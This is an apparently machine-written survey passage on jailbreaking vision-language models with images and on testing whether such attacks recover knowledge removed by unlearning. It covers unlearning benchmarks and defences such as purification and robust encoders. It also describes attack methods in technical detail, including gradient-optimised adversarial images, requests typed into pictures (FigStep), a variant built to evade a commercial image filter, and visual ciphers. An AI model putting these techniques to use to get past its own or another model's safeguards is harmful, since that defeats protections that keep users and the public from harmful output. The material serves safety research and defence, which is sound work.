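# Jailbreaking multimodal language models with images, and whether such attacks recover unlearned knowledge

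## How models read images, and what jailbreaking and unlearning are

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chat assistants that can describe a photograph or read a scanned form work this way. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. In a VLM, that input can be a picture, and a single altered picture can make the model answer many different requests of this kind.

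Unlearning is a more ambitious safeguard. A developer changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, which would leave a jailbreak nothing to release. Researchers doubt whether current methods remove knowledge or only hide it. An image attack offers one way to check: if a picture brings a supposedly deleted fact back, the fact was probably still in the model. (Only probably, because the attack itself may have supplied the answer.)

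### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a small open VLM that unlearning researchers were still using in late 2026. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from three parts. A vision encoder called CLIP, which earlier researchers had trained to match images with their captions, encodes the image. A projector, which is a small two-layer network, then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size that the third part, Vicuna, accepts. Vicuna is an ordinary language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

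The software first resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 squares, giving 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its attention layers mix information across the whole picture, so each vector also reflects what surrounds the patch. The projector then maps each vector to a longer one, called a visual token. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes 576 visual tokens of 4,096 numbers each in the 7-billion-parameter version. The length of a token depends on the language model, and *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a version with 5,120 numbers per token.

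To process text, the software splits a sentence into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one stored vector for each piece in a table. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model then puts the 576 visual tokens and the word vectors into one sequence, from which the language model generates its answer. The visual tokens, which don't come from the table or correspond to words, act as a soft prompt, a sequence of input vectors that need not match anything in the vocabulary.

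The language model nonetheless gets usable content from the visual tokens. Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens at an object's position and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of 576 tokens, with an average token. LLaVA-1.5 then failed to mention the object in 72% of the descriptions that had previously named it. They also found that the vectors at the visual token positions become more similar, layer by layer, to the vectors of words that describe the picture.

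The projector's output doesn't seem to need to be very precise. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 to 20% of the usual 558,000 image-caption pairs gave most of the benefit of projector training. They also found that averaging the weights of two projectors trained on different datasets produced one that worked at least as well as either. Their explanation is that the projector only has to place image vectors in a broad region that the language model can handle. They did not study attacks, but a language model that tolerates many vectors that match no word plausibly gives an attacker many possible inputs to try.

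Newer models keep the three-part design but change the sizes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a two-layer projector and a language model, with larger images producing more visual tokens. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Qwen3-VL also feeds output from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model.

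### Why an attacker can tune pixels more easily than words

Every step from pixel to output is a smooth calculation. A slightly brighter pixel gives slightly different visual tokens, which give slightly different probabilities for each possible next word. Someone with the model's weights can therefore compute a gradient, which lists how much a tiny change to each input number would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. A 336 by 336 colour image contains 338,688 of these numbers. The attacker creates an adversarial image by changing all of them slightly in the direction that makes the chosen output more likely, recomputing the gradient and repeating.

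Text can't be changed in small steps, because a vocabulary has no entries between its words. An attacker can compute a gradient for a word's vector, but the shifted vector will usually match no word, so the attacker can't type it. Text attacks have to test word swaps instead, which is slower and coarser. Images avoid this problem because visual tokens don't have to match words. The attacker is still limited to the visual tokens that the encoder and projector can produce from pixels.

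Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey, write the jailbreak objective as an optimisation problem. For an image $x$, a text prompt $t$ and a model $F$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; P\big(\text{forbidden content appears in } F(x+\delta,\,t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon .$$

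The constraint caps the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, no red, green or blue value may move by more than 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and a person would have trouble seeing the difference. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent, takes a step along the gradient and then trims any change that exceeds the cap. Since "forbidden content appears" is awkward to differentiate, attackers often choose a target text and maximise its probability. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ optimised by the same procedure over many images or questions at once.

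### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute exact gradients. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. With grey-box access, the attacker sees only output probabilities and has to estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the input and measuring how the probabilities change. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the text answers and relies on trial and error, hand-made pictures, or an image optimised against a different model in the hope that it also works on the target. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal models. Of these, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mixed several levels. Images or video featured in 58 of the 65.

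Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants, as judged by a stated rule. The rule can affect the rate as much as the attack does. A jailbreak study that counts any reply opening with agreement will report a higher rate than one that counts only replies with usable content. For unlearned models, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, a common test framework, count a text jailbreak as successful only if the model gives the correct forgotten answer, so a fluent and confident wrong answer is a failure. They also report how the attack changes scores on matched questions about other material, because an attack that raises every score has not specifically recovered the forgotten material.

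### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on the biography of Ada Vellum, an invented novelist from the invented town of Corrow. The developer then trains that copy to answer every question about her with "I can't discuss that person". A second copy is never trained on the biography. Neither copy names a town when asked where Vellum is from. But the first copy's weights still link Vellum to Corrow, and a reworded question or an altered picture may get it to name the town. The second copy has no such link. An attacker might get it to name some town, but it would name Corrow only by luck or because the attack itself included the name.

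Direct questions cannot tell these two copies apart, and a jailbreak can recover knowledge only from the first.

Two studies show that a model trained to decline questions can look as if it has forgotten the answers. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught a VLM private details about 400 synthetic faces and then tried to make it forget some of them. One of their methods, preference optimisation, trains the model to favour a reply that declines the question. It stopped the private answers with little loss of the model's other abilities. But membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to infer whether a given example was in its training data, showed that the model had not forgotten the details. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports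 the same pattern for text. Training a model towards replies like "I don't know" looked effective, with a forgetting score of 82% on people's years of birth, but the facts could still be extracted from the probabilities the model gave to candidate answers.

### The unlearning objective and four ways to pursue it

Unlearning starts with a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds what it should keep. Each example in these sets consists of an image, a question and an answer. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) define the aim as removing the forget set's influence while preserving the model's performance on the retain set and its general abilities. For pictures of people, Ma and colleagues narrow the target to the name, address or medical record that the model associates with a face. The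 model should still be able to describe the face, since the user can already see it.

The cleanest solution would be to retrain from scratch without the forget set, which produces a retain-only model that never learned the facts to be forgotten. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is far too expensive, so researchers use cheaper updates and compare the results against retain-only models in small experiments.

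Chen and colleagues use one notation for the common methods. In it, $x$ is an image with a question, $y$ is the correct answer, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. The loss on one example is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is small when that probability is high. $L_f$ is the average loss on the forget set, and $L_r$ is the average loss on the retain set.

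**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. Training lowers the loss on correct answers, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L_f .$$

The process has no built-in stopping point because $-\log p$ grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. Changing the weights further can always increase it, but this damages the model's other abilities, which depend on the same weights.

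**Gradient difference** adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_f + \lambda L_r ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts. The protection reaches only as far as the retain set does. An ability with no examples there may still go.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** puts a brake on the forgetting itself. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, and compares the two models' probabilities for the answer through $r = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

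$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma(-\beta r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating shows how the brake works. The push against $\log p_\theta$ has strength $2\sigma(\beta r)$. At the start $r = 0$ and the strength is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer has fallen to a ninth of its original probability, the strength is down to 0.2, and it keeps shrinking from there. Researchers often add $\lambda L_r$ here as well.

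**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the model's internal vectors and leaves the output probabilities out of the loss. It picks one layer and one fixed random direction $u$ of length 1, and trains the model so that forget-set inputs produce the vector $c\,u$ at that layer, whatever they are about:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2 .$$

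Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector at the chosen layer, $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ and $\mathbb{E}_r$ are averages over the forget and retain sets. The second term keeps the vectors for retain-set inputs close to what they were before unlearning. Later layers then receive noise instead of the information earlier layers had computed about a forgotten person.

Some comparisons count training a model to answer "I don't know" as another unlearning method. This training produces the first copy in the Vellum example, not the second, and Chen and colleagues caution that a model that abstains has not necessarily lost the knowledge.

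### Benchmarks that teach invented people

To test whether a model has forgotten something, researchers first need to know that it learned it, and from where. Real celebrities are poor test subjects because facts about them appear throughout the training data. Researchers therefore usually invent people, train the model further on facts about them, and then try to make it forget some of them. Ma and colleagues checked whether LLaVA already knew the private details of their invented people. Before this further training, its answers about 100 of the faces matched those details 3.4% of the time.

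Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, invented 500 people with computer-generated faces, home towns, jobs and hobbies. Each person has 14 questions, seven with the picture and seven in text alone, in multiple-choice, free-answer and fill-in-the-blank formats. The forget set is 5, 10 or 15% of the people (25, 50 or 75), and the rest form the retain set. A separate test set shows people from the forget set in new poses and rewords the questions, to catch a model that has lost only the exact examples. Profiles of 153 real celebrities are used to check for side effects. The benchmark also includes a system prompt that tells the model not to give out private information, which ranked last for forgetting on LLaVA-1.5.

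*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) builds on TOFU, an earlier text-only benchmark with 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. It matches each author with a generated face of suitable age and background, and includes 3,770 captioned pictures. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors. *MMUnlearner* (2025) reports that results are less stable on CLEAR than on MLLMU-Bench, and that the visual features models learn from CLEAR can be unstable enough to make unlearning hard to predict.

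The table shows the four methods' scores on CLEAR (Dontsov and colleagues) and on MLLMU-Bench with 10% of the people to be forgotten (Chen and colleagues).

| Model | CLEAR: score on forget set (lower means more forgotten) | CLEAR: score on retain set | MLLMU-Bench: forget quality (higher means more forgotten) | MLLMU-Bench: model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.687 | 0.421 |
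| Retain-only | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.774 | 0.066 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.781 | 0.400 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.749 | 0.382 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.707 | 0.428 |

Gradient ascent ruined the model in both studies, as expected from its formula. The results for gradient difference and RMU are harder to interpret, since both methods scored zero on CLEAR's retain set but kept nearly all of the model's utility on MLLMU-Bench. The benchmarks differ, but tuning probably explains a good part of the gap. Chen and colleagues tried 9 settings of gradient difference and 27 of RMU, and kept the one with the best balance of forgetting and utility. Methods with the same name can also differ between papers. The MLLMU-Bench paper's version of NPO compares against a model trained only on the retain set, while the standard version uses the frozen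 original model.

On CLEAR, the retain-only model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, still scores 0.19 on questions about them, because some answers can be guessed and some share wording with the correct ones. A model with no knowledge of these authors should therefore score about 0.19, and a score of 0.00 is a sign of damage. On MLLMU-Bench, the composite forget quality is nearly the same for a model trained on everyone (0.687) and one never trained on the people to be forgotten (0.696), and all four unlearned models score higher than both.

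Some individual measures do better than that composite. Chen and colleagues tested how well each measure separated models that had learned the target facts from models that had not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604 and fill-in-the-blank accuracy 0.626. ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and the correct one, scored 0.870. A statistical comparison of answer probabilities with those of a retain-only model scored 0.991, but it can only be used when such a model is available. A change of a few points in multiple-choice accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what a model knows.

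### Measuring recovery

The recovery rate is the share of the score lost through unlearning that an attack restores:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{attacked score} - \text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score} - \text{unlearned score}} .$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of the forget-set questions correctly before unlearning and 30% afterwards, and an adversarial image raises its score to 60%. The attack has restored 30 of the 50 lost points, so the recovery rate is also 60%. A rate of 0% means the attack did not raise the score, and 100% means it returned the score to its level before unlearning.

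Published figures under this name are not always comparable. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) both use it as above, for the proportion of forgotten knowledge that an attack restores. Chen and colleagues report only the numerator, so their figure for the example would be 30 points. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrains both the unlearned and the original model on related facts, then divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, the rate would be 75%. If retraining did not improve the unlearned model's 30% accuracy, this measure would still give 37.5%, while the formula above would give zero.

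The recovery rate can mislead in two cases. When unlearning barely lowers the score, the denominator is tiny, so small changes in the score move the rate a lot. On CLEAR, "I don't know" training lowered the forget-set score only from 0.35 to 0.33, so an attack that raised it by 0.01 would register as 50% recovery. The rate is more misleading when unlearning lowers the score too far. Gradient ascent lowered the same score to 0.00, while a model never trained on these authors scores 0.19. An intervention that only repaired the model's general ability to answer, and so raised its score to 0.19, would show a recovery rate of 54% without recovering a single forgotten fact.

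## One altered image that unlocks many harmful requests (2023)

In mid-2023 two groups of researchers showed that an image could make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, adjusted the pixels of a panda picture and found that the altered picture made a chat model answer harmful requests on subjects they hadn't used to make the adjustments. Shortly afterwards Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared image attacks with the text attacks of the time and found that only the image attacks worked reliably.

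### Tuning a picture on 66 sentences

Qi and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. The first two each join a vision encoder to the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, which learned to refuse harmful requests by imitating conversations with ChatGPT. Their version of LLaVA instead uses LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which had much heavier safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model to give answers that people prefer).

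The attack starts from examples of the output the attacker wants. Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and the human race as a whole, and searched for the image that makes the model most likely to write them:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} L(x), \qquad L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{66} \log p(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $y_i$ is one of the sentences, $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model outputs $y_i$ given image $x$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images the attacker may use. The formula contains no harmful request, because the attacker adds one as text only after the image is finished.

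The search method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that lowers $L$ and trims any change beyond the limit $\epsilon$. One round looks like this:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_k - \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big).$$

In this formula $\eta$ is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each value, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the trimming, or projection. If a red value starts at 120 and the limit is 16/255, it must stay between 104 and 136. If a step takes it to 137, the projection resets it to 136. Because of the sign function, a pixel with a weak gradient moves as far as a pixel with a strong one, so the attack quickly uses up the allowed change across the whole picture.

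Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with 8 sentences in each, so every sentence was used about 600 times. They made three images from the panda, limiting pixel changes to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and a fourth from random noise with no limit. A change of 64/255 is about a quarter of the full range and easy to see, but that hardly matters when the attacker is typing the requests, since nobody else has to look at the picture.

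### More harmful answers in every category

For the main test, the researchers put together 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4 and judged the answers by hand. A second, automatic test used 1,225 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that tends to draw toxic continuations. The researchers counted how often Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored the continuation above 0.5 on at least one of six attributes. The table gives both results as percentages. Its last row shows a text attack that the researchers tuned on the same 66 sentences.

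| Input to MiniGPT-4 | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Image, limit 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Image, limit 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Image, limit 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 67.2 |
| Image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
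| Text attack | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 |

Given an unaltered picture of a panda, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and for help with violence or crime, so there wasn't much safety training to defeat. The percentages are consistent with 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions in the four categories. If those counts are right, harmful answers rose from about 40% of all attempts to 67% with the least altered image and 82% with the image that could be altered without limit. Each figure for hostility to humanity would then be based on only 30 answers, and the drop from 73.3% to 53.3% would be a difference of six answers.

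The LLaVA results are stronger evidence that an image can overcome safety training. With no attack, LLaVA produced toxic continuations 9.2% of the time, and an image tuned on LLaVA itself raised that to 52.3%. InstructBLIP's rate rose from 34.2% to 61.3%.

### Why the image worked outside its corpus

The 66 sentences are insults, yet the image also led the model to produce misleading medical advice and guides to violent crime. Qi and colleagues explain this through prompt tuning. Earlier researchers had found that tuning a soft prompt on a few examples, with the model's weights frozen, can change a model's behaviour about as much as retraining it. Tuning an image does the same through the visual tokens. On this account, the insults served as examples of how a model without safeguards talks, and the image made the model talk that way about other subjects too. This idea motivated the attack,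 and the results are consistent with it but don't prove it.

The effect was also less general than a single "mode" would suggest. In the automatic test, the share of continuations that attacked someone's identity rose from 2.7% to as much as 17.4%, while sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 16.9% at most. The text attack, tuned on the same insults, made harmful answers about violence and crime less common than with no attack. So the corpus pulls the output towards its own subject, and tuning on insults doesn't automatically cause a wider loss of caution.

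Carlini and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism that may also contribute. Once a model has begun a reply with something harmful, it tends to continue in the same way, so an attacker only needs to control the first few words.

A corpus of insults doesn't contain a guide to arson, so that content must have come from the model's weights. The source would be much less clear if the attack's target text included the answer, which becomes a central problem when researchers use the same optimiser on unlearned models.

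### Images succeeded where text attacks failed

Carlini and colleagues tested whether safety training holds up against inputs optimised to defeat it. They began with ARCA and GBDA, two automated text attacks that were among the best available. Each could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation and had to make the model write a given toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

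The attacks' failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust, because the attacks also failed on most test cases with known solutions. To build these cases, the researchers used brute force to find short strings that make GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produce a particular unlikely word. They then tested whether the attacks could find any string with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Similarly, an attack's failure to bring back a fact is weak evidence of unlearning unless the attack works on a model that still has the fact.

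The image attack had a 100% success rate on the VLMs LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter and on two versions of MiniGPT-4. It started from random pixels, ran for at most 500 steps and needed only small changes. However, the test was lenient because any reply containing the target word counted as a success. In the text experiments, this included a Vicuna reply that opened with an insult and then said it was a joke.

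The image results showed that some input vectors make these models misbehave. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack could find words with the same effect.

### From unseen requests to unseen pictures

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, measured how well one image generalises. Unlike Qi and colleagues, they put requests into the objective. Each harmful request $q_i$ came with a target reply $a_i$ that opens by agreeing to help, and they looked for the image $x$ that maximises

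$$\sum_{i} \log p(a_i \mid q_i, x).$$

Niu and colleagues tuned an image on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. On a version of MiniGPT-4 built on LLaMA-2, the image succeeded on 88% of the requests used for tuning and 92% of the new ones. On MiniGPT-v2, both figures were 92%. Tuning an image for a single request worked only about 77% of the time. They infer that harmful requests are closely related, so an image tuned on many of them benefits from what they share. Their rule for success was loose, since it accepted some replies that only repeated or rephrased the request.

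A universal perturbation, which has to work on any picture, was much harder to find. For each of eight subjects, such as firearms or drugs, Niu and colleagues tuned one perturbation on 25 requests and 10 pictures, then tested it with 5 requests and 10 pictures. Success on the test set averaged about 12% on MiniGPT-4 and 15% on MiniGPT-v2, and ranged from 0% to 38% for individual subjects. The lower success isn't very surprising, because the attacker could choose every pixel freely in the first experiment, while here a limited change had to work on top of whatever the picture already showed. "Universal" can therefore mean that one image works across many requests or that one perturbation also works across many pictures, and only the first had high success rates.

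The same study bears out Carlini and colleagues' conjecture. Niu and colleagues took the visual tokens from a successful image, replaced each with a similar word vector from the vocabulary, and gave the resulting text to LLaMA-2 with no image. The closest matches worked on 30% of unseen requests. Trying up to 20 combinations of near matches raised this to 93%. GCG, a text attack that another group had published in 2023, reached 84% in the same comparison. Text attacks had largely caught up by early 2024, although image attacks could still be cheaper. (The text attack in Qi and colleagues' study took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack.)

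Adding vision may also weaken a model in other ways. In *Retention Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2024) estimated how much a picture or prompt can be changed before a model's output becomes toxic. They measured the toxicity of the model's answers to many generated variants of the input, without running an attack. Most of the VLMs they tested were less robust than the corresponding text-only language models.

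These success rates come from MiniGPT-4 and other VLMs of its generation, which were research prototypes, so they are a poor guide to current commercial models. But small open models remain vulnerable. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, describes a pixel attack called JaiLIP that nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests using BLIP-2, an open VLM.

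### Cleaning the picture before the model reads it

An adversarial image depends on a precise pattern of changes, so one defence is to disrupt the pattern. DiffPure adds random noise to the picture and then restores a clean version with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Qi and colleagues tested it on their images at three noise levels. For the image with no limit on pixel changes, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8% at all three levels, about the same as with an unaltered panda picture. Surprisingly, the image with the subtlest changes was the hardest to clean. Its rate fell from 53.6% to 37.5% at the middle noise level, but only to 48.1% and 49.8% at the other two.

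Purification also removes detail that the model needs. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that DiffPure cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in unaltered pictures from 37.1% to 20.9%. Their method, DiffCAP, adds noise only until the encoder's output stops changing much from one step to the next. Accuracy fell to 28.3% with DiffCAP, which took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

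DiffCAP worked very well against attacks that aim to spoil captions. Fu and colleagues measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones written by people. LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 on unaltered pictures and 3.1 on attacked ones. With DiffCAP, it scored 116.9 on the attacked pictures.

An attacker who knows about the purifier can optimise the image to survive it. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), such attacks can break diffusion-based defences by computing gradients back through the entire denoising process. DiffCAP kept most of its performance against informed attackers in Fu and colleagues' tests, but those attackers only approximated the purifier's gradient. An attack with the full gradient might do considerably better.

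Random noise can help even without a diffusion model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added it to attacked images and raised LLaVA's performance from near zero to roughly the level of models with hardened encoders. The benefit remained when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies of the image, but it did not extend to fully adaptive attackers with complete access.

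None of this protects an open model from the person running it. As Qi and colleagues point out, someone who downloads the weights can leave the purifier out.

### Encoders trained on attacked pictures

The other main defence is to harden the vision encoder through adversarial training. Developers attack the encoder with altered pictures during training, and teach it to give nearly the same output for an altered picture as for the original. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP made this way. Their outputs stay close to the original CLIP's, so a developer can put either one into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

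Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, tested an extension of Sim-CLIP against both of the earlier image jailbreaks. On a Vicuna-based LLaVA, it reduced the success rate of Niu and colleagues' attack from 34.0% to 19.3%. Against Qi and colleagues' attack, with a very loose limit of 128/255, it reduced toxic outputs from a LLaMA-2-based LLaVA from 62% to 34%. FARE reduced them to a similar 36%, but at 16/255 it did slightly worse than no defence (48% toxic outputs with FARE and 43% without, on 100 prompts). These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because Hossain and Imteaj made the attack images on MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA and don't describe optimising them again to defeat the new encoder.

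They also found almost no loss of ordinary ability, with caption scores on the Vicuna version falling from 118.9 to 115.3. Malik and colleagues found a larger loss when they retrained the original Sim-CLIP at a higher resolution. Caption scores on the same dataset fell from 121.3 to 106.8, and accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 42.9% to 24.9%.

Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's original outputs limits how robust an encoder can become. They trained LLaVA to use encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained from scratch on web-scale collections of images and captions. The table shows average scores on unaltered images and under their strongest attack at 8/255.

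| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Question accuracy (%), unaltered | Question accuracy (%), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

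The large-scale encoder is clearly better than FARE and Sim-CLIP on both counts, but an attack still removes about half of the model's performance. It is also harder to adopt because the developer has to train the VLM around it. Adversarially training the VLM can't replace a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, caption scores on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strongest attack dropped to zero.

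These scores measure resistance to spoiled captions and wrong answers when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. A jailbreaker doesn't need to keep the change small, so Qi and colleagues doubted that adversarial training would help much. Newer results are more encouraging than they expected. Malik and colleagues report that their robust models produced substantially less toxic output at every attack strength they tried, even though the attacker had full access to the models and they had not been trained against jailbreaks. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) describes a similar test of large-scale robust encoders, using Qi and colleagues' attack at 128/255. Every model in that comparison remained vulnerable to attacks that drew out identity-based abuse and threats.

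## Harmful requests written, drawn or implied in pictures (2023 to 2026)

An attacker can also put the harmful request itself into an ordinary picture, without optimising its pixels, because a VLM can read signs and recognise objects. This requires only black-box access, so it works on commercial chat assistants as well as open models. In September 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. According to The Stack's *OpenAI faces novel jailbreak risks with GPT-4v image service*, the company had to address the risk that people would use images to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

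A picture that conveys a harmful request contains no answer to it, so these attacks would be a fair test of unlearning. However, FigStep, the best known of them, has recovered little from unlearned models.

### FigStep: a request typed into an image

In *FigStep* (2023, published at AAAI in 2025), Gong, Ran and colleagues reworded each harmful request as the heading of an unfinished list and turned it into a picture of black text on a white background. They paired the picture with a harmless text prompt asking the model to complete the list. They tested 500 requests on ten forbidden topics and judged the answers by hand. A request counted as a success if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer.

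FigStep succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open VLMs, compared with 44.8% for the same requests typed as ordinary questions. Part of this gap comes from CogVLM, which gave prohibited answers to only 8.2% of typed questions, mostly because it handled questions without a picture badly and often replied that the image didn't contain the information. Without CogVLM, the averages are 81.6% and 52.1%.

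The version of MiniGPT-4 built on LLaMA-2 gives clearer evidence. On the seven topics where it usually refused typed questions, the attack's success rate rose from 5.1% to 76.9%. The other three topics covered requests for expert advice, and the model already answered 67.3% of those.

Gong and colleagues then used 50 of the requests to find out how much of the effect came from the picture and how much from the wording. The table gives success rates in percent.

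| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| All of FigStep's wording, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Ordinary question, in a picture | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The second and fourth rows contain the same words, so the picture clearly affected the results. But on two of the three models, putting an ordinary question into a picture worked less well than typing it. FigStep also needed the unfinished list, which gave the model a task to continue.

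FigStep also did better than Qi and colleagues' adversarial image, which was optimised but not tuned to any particular request. On 150 requests that the LLaMA-2 version of MiniGPT-4 had always refused in text, FigStep succeeded on 82% of those about illegal activity, 38% of those about hate speech and 86% of those about malware, compared with 30%, 6% and 10% for the adversarial image.

FigStep was less effective on commercial models. It succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4V and 48% on GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 28% for typed questions. OpenAI had added a tool to detect harmful text in images. A variant of FigStep designed to evade that tool succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o.

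Simple defences did little. Gong and colleagues added an instruction to check pictures for harmful text, which lowered attack success from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, and made no difference on LLaVA. A text-recognition tool could read about 89% of the pictures, but when they passed the extracted text to LLaMA-2 for a safety check, it judged only 40% of it harmful.

### Requests that the model has to work out

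By 2026, researchers were testing attacks in which neither the text nor the picture states the request openly. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, presented at the ICML conference, compared four:

- **Visual cipher:** a row of symbols encodes the request, and a second picture gives the word for each symbol.
- **Object replacement:** a harmless object takes the place of a harmful one in a scene that still suggests the original.
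- **Text replacement:** a harmless term takes the place of a harmful one on something like a book cover or film poster, and the rest of the design suggests the original.
- **Analogy riddle:** the model has to solve a picture puzzle to find the harmful term.

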